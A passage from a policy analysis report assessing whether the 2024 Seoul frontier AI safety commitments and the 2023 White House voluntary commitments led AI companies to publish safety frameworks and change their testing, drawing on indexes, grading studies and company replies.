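Microsoft came closest to being a fourth. It said that it and OpenAI had together defined capability thresholds that would trigger a review by a joint safety board before a model's release. But it had not published the thresholds or any details of past reviews, and OpenAI's framework did not apply to Microsoft, even though OpenAI shared its models with Microsoft. Meta had begun testing its Llama 3 models for some dangerous abilities, including help with weapons and cyberattacks, but had not committed to any particular response to the results. Stein-Perlman knew of no other signatory that had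 assessed its models for dangerous capabilities or set any thresholds.

The central promise therefore required Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to keep, and perhaps improve, a document they already had. The other 13 companies had to write one in about nine months, and most of them would have to decide for the first time which risks they considered intolerable.

On signing day, OpenAI (2024) described the commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken". When the deadline arrived, OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) reported progress by pointing to the framework from December 2023, which predated the pledge by five months.

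Thirteen of the signatories had no framework, so "lowest common denominator" is a poor description of this part of the text. The drafters took a practice of the leading companies and asked the other signatories to adopt it. Anthropic had wanted something like this when it announced its policy in 2023, hoping the policy would provide "useful inspiration" to policymakers and other companies. OpenAI's framework acknowledged the policies that others had published.

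### Thresholds of the companies' own choosing

The commitments require companies to have thresholds but don't specify where to put them. Tech Monitor reported that there was no agreed definition. Governments had only begun to work on shared thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, 27 countries agreed at the end of the summit to develop them, including for help with building biological and chemical weapons.

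The existing frameworks already differed on such points. A model might give experienced biologists meaningful help in making a known weapon but be of little use to beginners. OpenAI would rate that model medium risk under its framework and could release it. Anthropic's policy would require level 3 precautions for the same model if that help substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Both companies could follow their own rules and comply fully with the Seoul text.

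A less careful company could go much further and declare that the risk from biological weapons becomes intolerable only when a model can design and produce a new pathogen with no human help. If it explained its reasoning, gave an example and promised to stop at that point, it would meet most of the requirements of commitments II and IV, and it probably wouldn't have to stop anything for years.

Critics had this worry about the leaders as well. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a mostly favourable review, the blogger thezvi thought the "critical" thresholds and the "high" threshold for autonomy were too high.

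Stein-Perlman considered the position of the thresholds and the adequacy of the safeguards "absolutely crucial" to any such policy, but "hard to evaluate or set commitments about". Anthropic's policy illustrates the difficulty, since its higher levels describe systems that nobody had built. Anthropic also acknowledged disagreements about every part of the exercise, from which threats are realistic to how much extra risk matters. A numerical threshold agreed in Seoul might have looked clearly wrong a year later.

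This is a good argument against writing a full set of thresholds into the text, but a weaker one against a minimum standard for one or two risks. OpenAI's "high" level and one of Google DeepMind's levels both describe a model that helps people with little training create biological threats, and Anthropic was working on tests in the same area. The three companies that had thought hardest about the question were close enough that the governments could at least have proposed a common minimum.

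Despite these reservations, part of Stein-Perlman thought the pledge was "amazing" and the best available short of every company committing to a specific policy. His main fear was that readers would not look closely at what the companies wrote. He thought people tended to notice only whether a company had a plan, so a company might get away with publishing an almost meaningless framework.

### The White House items as "current best practices"

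In a passage before the eight Seoul commitments, the companies also affirm that they will implement "current best practices" for frontier AI safety. The list that follows contains the eight White House commitments from July 2023, in the same order and in nearly the same words as their original headings. The White House had presented these promises as new protections, but ten months later the Seoul text listed them as practices that good companies already followed.

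Some items were fairly described as current best practice. External red-teaming was common among the leading companies, and the labelling of AI-generated content had improved since July 2023. By the time of the summit, OpenAI had introduced a tool for identifying images made by its DALL-E 3 model and was attaching information about their origin to the files. But a practice can be the best current one even if only one company follows it, so the description does not show that most signatories did these things.

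In repeating the headings, the Seoul commitments also dropped most of the specific demands under them. Companies promise to "work toward information sharing", but not to establish or join a forum. They promise to "invest in" safeguards against insider threats, but the commitments omit the rule about which staff may have access to model weights. The item on reporting weaknesses leaves out bounties and unsafe behaviour.

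None of this mattered much to the nine signatories that had already accepted the full White House text, but the other seven accepted only the shortened version.

| Signatories | Framework on 21 May 2024 | Already accepted the White House items |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft | No | Yes |
| G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu | No | No |

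On paper, the seven companies in the last row had the most to change. They committed to a new document and eight further promises on the same day, and they included companies from France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates that the White House commitments had not covered. If the Seoul commitments improved any company's practice, these seven are among the most likely cases. But they may already have been testing their models without having promised to, and there is little public evidence of what they were doing in May 2024.

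The Seoul commitments also apply only to "frontier" models, which they define as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose best model was a year behind OpenAI's could therefore publish a framework on time, say it had no frontier models and leave the framework unused. The July 2023 scope clause had left a similar gap.

Another obstacle was that most signatories, in Stein-Perlman's view, did not employ people who worked on evaluating dangerous capabilities. He also thought that a good framework needed the right spirit as well as the right headings. A company without such staff could copy the structure of Anthropic's policy in a few weeks, but it would have to hire someone with the expertise to run the tests.

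## How many companies published safety frameworks after Seoul, and why

Thirteen of the original Seoul signatories still had to write a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Seven have since published one, six of them within the same nine days that February. The remaining six signatories have not published one.

### The twenty signatories

Four more companies signed after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the signatories' documents, lists twelve that had published a framework by December 2025. Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of these frameworks for *Silent Revision* and still counted twelve publishers in September 2026. Zhu may have started from the existing list, so this is not a fully independent check. But the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks,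 also found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai) in the July 2026 edition of its report card, the *AI Safety Index*.

The table uses Zhu's dates. An asterisk marks the four companies that signed later.

| Signatory | First framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 |
| Google | 17 May 2024 |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 |
| Magic* | 2 July 2024 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 |
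| G42 | 6 February 2025 |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 |
| xAI | 10 February 2025, as a draft |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 |
| NVIDIA* | 17 February 2025 |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI*, MiniMax* | None |
| IBM | None, only a summary of its existing governance |
| Samsung | Only a framework for on-device AI |

The pledge cannot have prompted all twelve frameworks. Three came before it, and Magic's may have come before Magic signed, since the UK government recorded the extra signatories on 7 February 2025, seven months after Magic published its framework. The pledge could have prompted the other eight.

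Whether Naver belongs among the eight depends on what counts as a framework. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, published in September 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung counted only four publishers, omitting Naver, whose document had been out since June. They may have missed it or decided that it did not meet their definition. METR's own comparison of the twelve documents shows no capability thresholds in Naver's, although thresholds are central to what the companies promised in Seoul.

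### The rush before Paris

No company published a first framework between early July 2024 and the end of January 2025. Seven then did so in fifteen days, and none has since. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said that the development of frameworks had "accelerated significantly" and that over half of them dated from 2025. Both statements were true, but no company had published a first framework for nine months.

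The nine days from 3 to 11 February were about 3% of the time the companies were given in Seoul to publish their frameworks. If each company had picked a date for its own reasons, we would expect at most one to publish in those nine days.

Meta published its framework, and G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Cohere followed within eight days. Most of them must have had drafts ready, because a large company can hardly write such a document and get its lawyers and executives to approve it in a few days. If the companies were copying each other instead of meeting a deadline, that could explain why each released its draft on a particular day, but not why all six had drafts.

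Another possibility is that companies like to have something to announce at a summit, whether or not they have promised it. No company published its first framework around the next summit, which took place in India on 19 and 20 February 2026, according to the schedule in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the companies most willing to publish had already done so.

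It is harder to estimate how many frameworks the pledge added. Before Seoul, three companies had published frameworks, at intervals of three and five months. At that pace, two or three more would have appeared by mid-February 2025, but nine did. Three companies are too few to establish a reliable trend, though, and adoption might have sped up without the pledge once there were published examples to copy.

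The bunching of publication dates is better evidence that Seoul affected when companies published than that it affected whether they published, because a deadline can change the date even for a company that would have published anyway. Microsoft had already worked with OpenAI on thresholds for reviewing new models before Seoul, so it could well have published something in 2025 or 2026 without the pledge. There is less reason to assume this of G42, which had no known plans for a framework. I think G42's framework is the most likely to exist because of Seoul.

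### The signatories that missed the deadline

Six of the thirteen companies that needed to write a framework had published something by 10 February, if xAI's draft counts. Cohere published a day late. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu published nothing, while IBM and Samsung produced documents of a different kind.

Missing the deadline had few visible consequences. That month, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) published a tracker that gave an F to six of the 16 original signatories, presumably the six without a proper framework. Seventeen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last of nine companies and told it to publish a framework.

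Mistral replied that the index penalised companies like itself, whose model weights anyone can download. The company said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can build in the safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about the index, but it doesn't explain why Mistral promised a framework in Seoul. Meta also let people download its models, and it published a framework a week before the deadline.

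Zhipu did better, coming fifth in the same index, two places above xAI, which had published a framework. The institute graded companies on many things besides frameworks, so Zhipu's lack of one hurt its ranking relatively little.

Mistral's reply is also relevant to whether customer demand led companies to publish. If business customers had insisted on seeing a framework, Mistral would have had a strong reason to write one. Customers may have influenced what some frameworks covered, since Cohere's covers insecure code and illegal discrimination, which are natural worries for a company buying a chatbot. But it is hard to see why customers would all have wanted frameworks in the second week of February.

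### Companies that never signed

The Future of Life Institute found no published framework by mid-2026 from DeepSeek or Alibaba, neither of which signed in Seoul. Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, the Chinese companies that did sign, have not published one either. Signing made no visible difference to publication in China, so the lack of frameworks from DeepSeek and Alibaba does not show that the pledge led other companies to publish.

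One reason may be that Chinese developers look to their government for safety rules. The Future of Life Institute accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu of deferring to regulation, and thought the companies' grades for safety frameworks mostly reflected the rules they operate under. If so, a framework is less useful to these companies, whether or not they promised one.

Some non-signatories made other voluntary pledges, however. China's AI Industry Alliance has its own AI Safety Commitment, which stresses compliance, transparency and controllability, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026). An earlier copy of METR's index links to an article from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on how the Chinese commitments mirror the Seoul ones. The article's title names DeepSeek among the companies converging with Western ones. DeepSeek is therefore a poor example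 of how a company behaves without a pledge. If the Chinese pledge borrowed from Seoul, comparing DeepSeek with the signatories would also understate the Seoul pledge's effect.

The White House commitments allow a slightly better comparison. Sixteen companies made them, and ten of those later signed the Seoul commitments too. Three of the ten already had a safety framework, and five of the other seven (Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA) later published one. None of the six that did not sign the Seoul commitments (Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability) is among the twelve companies that published frameworks.

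Much of this large gap is probably a selection effect. Palantir and Salesforce mainly build products on top of AI models, and Scale AI is best known for preparing training data, so all three had less reason to sign a pledge about frontier models or to write a framework for them. Apple trains its own models, which makes it the most useful comparison of the six, but one company is limited evidence.

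Companies in the same country signed the same text on the same day but responded differently, which also shows how much depended on the individual company. In South Korea, Naver published a framework within a month, while Samsung wrote one that covered only on-device AI. In the United Arab Emirates, G42 met the deadline, but the Technology Innovation Institute published nothing.

### Publishing a framework and testing a model

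A company can publish a framework on time without having tested anything, and outsiders usually learn about testing only if the company chooses to describe it. A deadline's effect on publication dates will therefore be clear even if the deadline has no effect on testing.

Many of the documents also describe what a company intends to do later. Magic promised in its policy to develop detailed tests before deploying its most advanced coding models. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

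The Future of Life Institute's grades for risk assessment are weak evidence that safety frameworks improved companies' practices. The five companies with frameworks scored between D- and C+, while the four without all got an F. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which got the three C+ grades, were testing for dangerous abilities before Seoul. The other two were Meta, with a D+, and xAI, with a D-, and Meta had also begun some of this testing before it signed. The graders also worked largely from public information.

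xAI shows how far a framework can be from a safety programme. Sixteen months after its first draft, the institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. It also found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model, which is the main thing a framework is supposed to provide.

Zhipu has no published safety framework, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to allow for safety testing, because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Measuring caution by published frameworks would miss this delay. It would also be wrong to credit the delay to Seoul without evidence that the pledge influenced it.

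A researcher trying to show that the pledge changed testing would look for a company that first tested for dangerous abilities between signing and the deadline, and for internal records tying that decision to the pledge. Amazon, Cohere and G42 would be good candidates. The dates of their frameworks do not show whether the pledge changed their testing.

### What the later frameworks contain

The late adopters borrowed from the leaders. Microsoft rates dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical, the same four levels that OpenAI used in 2023. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" are close to Google's "critical capability levels" in both name and function. A month after Google said it would aim to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, Naver said it would test every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Effective compute and performance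 are different, and it isn't obvious how anyone would measure a sixfold increase in performance.

Fewer companies adopted the most difficult promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine common elements appear in each of the twelve documents. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contain all nine. The next table covers four of the elements for the other nine companies. The last column covers elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's full capabilities so that a weak test does not make it look safe.

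| Company | Capability thresholds | Halting deployment | Halting development | Full elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | No |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No | No |

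All twelve documents address accountability, safeguards for released models and updating the policy. These sections are fairly easy to write. A promise to stop work on a model could cost a company the most, and several late adopters left it out in whole or in part. Downs and colleagues would lead us to expect roughly this from a pledge that nobody enforces.

Of the thirteen companies that had to write a framework, only Meta, G42 and Microsoft produced one with the thresholds and the promises to halt development and deployment that the Seoul text requires. Amazon came close. Cohere's framework has neither thresholds nor promises to halt, and mostly covers other subjects, such as malware and child sexual exploitation.

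METR recorded whether each element was present but did not assess its quality. Meta defined its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a dangerous model might fall below them if a similar one was already available. Its framework also promised to protect model weights from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which, on the most permissive reading, let Meta protect them only when doing so was in its commercial interest.

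xAI did set a number, which most companies avoided. Its December 2025 version allowed deployment if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. A model could therefore fail 49% of the time and still pass. Having a measurable threshold is of little use if the threshold is that lenient.

The leading companies' commitments were not consistently firmer. Google released a second version of its framework on 4 February 2025, during the same rush of publications, and warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. The Seoul text does not make a company's promise conditional on what its competitors do.

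#### Two sets of grades

Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project checked whether the 16 original signatories had kept their promises. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge, including Meta and xAI, both of which had published documents. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-. The group thought that all the risk thresholds were vague, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's. It is an advocacy group and its grades involve a good deal of judgement, but its complaint about thresholds recurs in later, more detailed work.

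*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve frameworks that December. Its 65 weighted criteria come from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

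These low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark. Aviation has had decades to learn from its accidents, while the oldest AI framework was about two years old. A company that went from having no framework to scoring 18% had still improved, at least on paper.

A fairer standard is what other AI companies had published. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the highest score among the twelve on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. Late adopters could therefore have written much stronger documents by copying more from their competitors.

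The gap was widest on governance, where the companies' best practices combined would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, three companies scored 25%, and the rest scored nothing. Seven of the twelve scored nothing on internal audit. Companies can't blame a lack of know-how for failing to appoint a risk officer, as they reasonably can for failing to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system.

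Stelling and colleagues graded documents and did not check what companies did. Their scores also depended more on whether a commitment was present than on how good it was, so even these results may overstate how well companies did.

### European and American law

By 2026 companies had a much stronger reason than Seoul to maintain a framework. The EU's code of practice requires developers that sign it to give regulators a framework. California's frontier AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

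The European Union's code of practice and the frontier AI laws in California and New York cannot have required the first frameworks, because all twelve companies had published theirs by 17 February 2025. The European Commission published the final code in July 2025, California's law followed later that year, and New York passed its law after that.

Companies may have been preparing for EU rules. The EU's AI Act already existed by February 2025, and AI developers gave feedback on its code through several rounds of drafting, according to a statement on the final code on *AI Act Documents*, a website about the law. A company that sold models in Europe could see that it would probably need a framework soon, which would have made the Seoul promise easier to keep. This may help explain why Amazon and Microsoft published frameworks and Inflection did not. It does not explain why they published that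 week, because the code was still five months from completion.

The legal deadlines later caused some clustering of publications too. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework on 19 December 2025, and xAI replaced its risk policy with a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework" on 30 December, two days before California's law took effect. The Future of Life Institute also linked several leading companies' updates to the approaching American and European deadlines.

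The law does not seem to have made the promises stronger. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions and found roughly 300 significant changes to existing commitments. About three quarters weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share was 78% in revisions before 2026 and 72% afterwards, a small difference given only six revisions in each period. But companies also added 173 new commitments. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because language models did much of the sorting and no second person checked it independently.

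In September 2025, Google weakened its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The earlier version gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a substantial acceleration. The new version keeps the word "substantially" but drops the example, so outsiders have no figure to check.

In one case the law may even have given a company a reason to do less. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". Its earlier commitment was stricter than the European code, which requires an assessment at least once a year.

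California's law also limits how much credit the Seoul pledge deserves for the frameworks of the biggest American companies. If the law would have passed anyway, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would probably have had to publish by January 2026, so the pledge brought their frameworks forward by eleven months at most. That still matters because models improve so quickly, but it is a much smaller effect than creating a practice that would not otherwise exist.

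The pledge could have had a larger effect if it helped produce the law. Legislators may find it easier to require a document that a dozen companies already publish than to invent a new one. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks before Seoul, so legislators would have had a model to work from without the pledge.

For companies that these laws do not cover, the Seoul promise may still be the main reason to publish. It has not been enough to get the eight signatories without a proper framework to publish one. Some of them may have given a framework to European regulators without publishing it, which would satisfy the code but not the Seoul promise.

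## Scores and company accounts of follow-through on the White House commitments

Outsiders judged follow-through on the White House commitments by scoring what the companies had disclosed or by asking them what they had done. They could not count published documents, as researchers did after Seoul, because the commitments had no deadline and did not require a safety framework. In the most thorough attempt, Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on public evidence up to 31 December 2024. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%.

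These figures do not show how the companies' conduct changed after they signed. However, Wang and colleagues also published the evidence behind each score, and much of it is dated, so readers can check whether a practice is older than the pledge.

### How the scoring worked

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. Three of them covered red-teaming: whether a company tested its models with its own staff, whether it used outside experts, and whether the tests covered every risk on the White House's list. The researchers collected blog posts, technical reports and policies from each company. They also used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find what each company had done on each indicator since the beginning of 2023, and checked the links it returned. They ignored leaks and press reports.

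Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average company earned about half the points, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore roughly midway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the commitments.

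Wang and colleagues often resolved that vagueness in the companies' favour. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though they thought encryption on its platforms prevented the detection of child exploitation.

| Commitment | Average score | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for images and audio | 92% | Half the companies had no relevant model and got full marks |
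| Public reports | 64% | Every company described what its models could do |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for sharing with government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for covering every listed risk |
| Great challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
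| Bounties | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Model-weight security | 23% | Ten companies scored zero |

The average score for model-weight security is 22.9% in the results but 17% in the abstract. The difference is probably due to Palantir, which received all three points by default because, as far as the scorers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Counting those points gives 11 out of 48, or 22.9%, and leaving them out gives 8, or 16.7%. The default points also give Palantir the highest score of any signatory for model-weight security.

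The overall average also differs between versions of the paper, from 52% in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings in October 2025 to 53% in the version that contains the evidence for every company. The figures here come from the version with the evidence.

### Points that do not reflect a change

Nobody has scored the companies on the same indicators as of July 2023, so there is no baseline to compare the scores with. Because the search for evidence went back to January 2023, a company could also earn points for something it was already doing six months before it signed.

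Some of the evidence is even older. Salesforce received the point for protecting children based on a 2019 announcement about a task force. Two of Meta's 20 points, for a climate partnership and a teaching programme, rest on documents from 2022. A pledge made in 2023 cannot have caused these actions, though it is reasonable to count them as compliance.

Companies received many more points of this kind under the labelling commitment. Eight had no flagship model that generated images or audio, yet each received all four points. That added 13 percentage points to each of their overall scores and accounted for more than a quarter of Salesforce's total. The eight companies that did have such models still averaged about 84% on this commitment, so the default points do not fully explain the high scores.

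In other places the scoring was harsh, because companies got no credit for practices they did not describe in enough detail. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 red-teaming exercises by its own staff and two by outsiders, but scored zero for both. IBM and Nvidia sell products that help customers detect insider threats, but neither got the point for insider threat detection because neither made clear that it used those products to protect its own models. Only Anthropic earned that point on its merits, because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider risk programme. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, except for the public reports, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did.

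The average bounty score of 34% understates compliance for a different reason. Under the White House text, companies could either start a new bounty or include AI systems in an existing one. Wang and colleagues scored these options as separate indicators, so a company that did only one got 50%. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies complied in full.

Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024 without checking whether it was powerful enough to fall within the scope clause. A company could therefore lose points for not meeting a commitment that did not yet apply to it.

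### When OpenAI's practices began

OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points and has the best public record from before the signing, so it is a good case for separating old practices from new ones. The tally below is this report's own and combines the sources Wang and colleagues cite with what OpenAI had published by July 2023.

| Commitment | Points | Date of the cited evidence | Documented before 21 July 2023 |
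|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | Two from 2024, one from an unknown month in 2023 | 3 |
| Information sharing | 4 | After signing | None known |
| Model-weight security | 2 | After signing | None known |
| Bounties | 2 | April 2023 | 2 |
| Labels for images and audio | 4 | 2024 | Only a visible mark on images, not counted here |
| Public reports | 5 | 2024 | 4 |
| Research on societal risks | 3 | Two from 2024, one from both 2023 and 2024 | None clearly |
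| Great challenges | 2 | One from 2024, one undated | None known |

Judging only by the dates of the cited documents, OpenAI's record looks like a response to the pledge. The evidence for 20 points dates from after the signing, and the evidence for only two clearly dates from before it. The evidence for the other three can't be dated without more information.

But Wang and colleagues cited recent documents because they were looking for evidence about o1, OpenAI's flagship model at the end of 2024. They based six of the points on o1's system card. OpenAI had covered much of the same material in its GPT-4 system card, before it signed. With those practices included, at least nine of the 25 points reflect things OpenAI was already doing when it signed.

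Nine is a minimum, because a practice can be older than the first public document about it. For example, OpenAI had almost certainly restricted access to its model weights before it described its access system in 2024. The four points for information sharing and most of the four for labelling are the most likely to reflect new behaviour. On information sharing, the Frontier Model Forum did not exist when the companies signed. On labelling, OpenAI had put a row of coloured squares on DALL-E 2's images since April 2022, but it acknowledged in the model's system card that users could crop the mark out.

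The two points for bounties are doubtful even as a measure of compliance. One of the study's criteria is that the bounty should encourage people to report safety issues with the model, but OpenAI's programme did not pay for such reports. Wang and colleagues nonetheless credited OpenAI with extending the programme to "model issues", citing the April 2023 announcement.

### Early and late signatories

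The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Apple, which scored lowest, signed in July 2024, only five months before evidence collection ended.

The first seven companies' practices may already have matched the commitments, which would be a selection effect. The White House had exchanged drafts with the companies for months, so the commitments were likely to resemble what at least some of them were doing. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the first group's business practices were a better match for the commitments. They acknowledge that this group also had slightly longer to publish evidence, but give this less weight because both groups had more than 15 months.

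The gap could also mean that the commitments failed to raise the later signatories' scores, but a single set of scores cannot show whether they did. The September group's 44.6% would be a large improvement if they would have scored 25% on the day they signed, but almost no change if they would have scored 44%. The gap at the end of 2024 would be the same in both cases.

Selection probably explains much of it. Building frontier models is not the main business of Palantir, Salesforce or Scale AI, so parts of the text fit them poorly from the start. Wang and colleagues themselves criticise the White House for giving such different companies nearly identical commitments.

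Points that companies received by default also make the difference look smaller. Without the labelling commitment for companies that had no image or audio model, and without Palantir's default points for security, the averages would be about 67% and 37%, and the gap would grow from 24 percentage points to about 30.

Inflection was an exception among the July 2023 signatories, scoring only 36.7%, below the September average. The other six July signatories averaged 74.4%. All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, and Inflection did not. Membership earned each of them two of the 30 points, or about seven percentage points of their lead. The rest of the lead may have more to do with size and resources than with when they signed, though one company is weak evidence.

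### One year after the first signatures

In July 2024 MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done about each commitment. All but Inflection replied, according to Wang and colleagues. The magazine found that companies had done more on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research than on sharing information, letting outsiders report flaws and publishing reports. The Benton Institute's summary of the article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), adds that it was unclear whether the companies would have taken these measures anyway.

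Some of this progress was in areas where the companies had started work before they signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all already red-teaming their models, and safety research is such a broad category that nearly any large developer could cite some. Watermarking is the exception, since the wording of the pledge suggests that not every company had a watermark in July 2023.

Stein-Perlman was more critical. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written for the same anniversary, he said that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often in a weak form. He also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves.

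A Meta spokesperson confirmed to Transformer that the company did not specifically test for self-replication, but said it did assess its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which could be considered a precursor. Using evidence up to the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues still found no sign of a self-replication test at Meta, Microsoft or Amazon.

Meta's case is unusually informative because there is evidence from before and after the pledge. Its July 2023 report on Llama 2 described no self-replication test, and a year later the company said it had none. If the pledge was going to improve any company's testing, one would expect to see it here, but on the available evidence Meta did not catch up with the leaders on this point. It may not have broken its promise, given the scope clause and the loose wording.

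Google may have gone further. In a January 2025 letter, it mentioned early research evaluating "self-proliferation" in its models, along with deception and cybersecurity. But it listed this work under research on societal risks, whereas the White House had put self-replication under red-teaming. That makes it slightly less likely that Google began the work to satisfy the red-teaming commitment.

Stein-Perlman also said that the bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important problems, such as jailbreaks or getting a model to help with misuse, and that OpenAI's excluded problems with its models altogether. He still thought the wording was vague enough that such programmes "arguably" complied. The companies had generally taken the less demanding option in the text, and paying people to find security flaws was already a familiar practice.

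Anthropic came closer to what the drafters seem to have wanted. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 announcement that the company was expanding an invitation-only bounty to cover universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects. The expansion came after the commitments, so they may have prompted it. But Anthropic's business depends on customers trusting its safeguards, so it had a good reason to pay for jailbreaks without any pledge.

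### Companies' own accounts

Wang and colleagues found that eight of the 16 companies had published something about their progress or their conduct in relation to the commitments. Some claimed a lot on very little evidence. In its progress report, Salesforce said it encouraged outsiders to find flaws through its bug bounty, but did not say that the bounty covered its AI systems. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing details of its models, which it had promised to do under a separate commitment. Google mentioned conferences and other meetings in its progress report, but did not make clear whether it shared anything there that was not already public.

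Wang and colleagues were more impressed by Anthropic's tracking page, which lists every commitment the company has made and the actions it believes fulfil each one. This makes compliance easier to check. If the page also gave the date each practice began, it would help show whether the company was already doing what it committed to.

In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked the companies for written statements on the specific actions they had taken to align with the White House commitments and with a separate February 2024 agreement on deceptive AI content in elections. In Amazon's reply, Schrantz (2025) wrote that the company continued to invest in safety "in line with those commitments", but this does not imply that Amazon changed anything.

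The Brennan Center did not ask when each practice had started or whether the company would have adopted it anyway. Many companies sent long lists of activities, and several items in the replies to the Brennan Center were older than the pledge:

- Palantir cited a bug bounty that it had launched in 2019 and expanded in 2020, years before it signed in September 2023.
- OpenAI listed a grant programme on democratic input into AI, which it had announced in May 2023.
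- Google included a map of part of the human brain, the product of more than ten years of research, among its efforts to address society's greatest challenges. It described its commitments as building on work it had begun in 2014.

OpenAI started its bug bounty programme three months before the July commitments. In its letter, however, OpenAI says it started the programme "as described in our October 16 2023 update", which could easily lead a reader to think the programme was a response to the commitments.

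Microsoft replied only about the election agreement. Palantir said that most of the White House text concerned developing foundation models, which was not its business, so it had tried to follow the spirit of the commitments by helping customers use AI responsibly.

Inflection gave the most revealing reply, because it admitted several gaps. Eighteen months after promising outside tests, the company said it was "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams to evaluate our AI models". It had no formal watermarking system and was still planning regular public reports on its models. Yet according to Wang and colleagues, Inflection had said in 2023 that it commissioned outside experts for red-teaming. Either its outside testing had lapsed or one of the two statements was careless.

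In its reply, Inflection said that it encrypted its model weights and let only authorised staff with additional background checks handle them. Wang and colleagues had given it zero for model-weight security because its public documents mentioned restrictions on data and code but not on weights. The company's word is weak evidence, but it suffices to show that a company scored zero may have had protections it did not publish.

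### Improvements with a date and a link to the pledge

An improvement should count as evidence that the commitments changed a company's conduct only if it began during the negotiations or after the company signed. There should also be some reason to connect it with the pledge besides its appearance on a list of achievements. Few of the claimed improvements meet both conditions.

| Claimed step | When it began | Link to the pledge |
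|---|---|---|
| Palantir's bug bounty | 2019 | Listed as progress, but four years too early |
| OpenAI's bug bounty | April 2023 | Listed as progress, but three months too early |
| Salesforce's 19 internal red-teaming exercises | Not clear from Wang and colleagues' account | Listed in its progress report |
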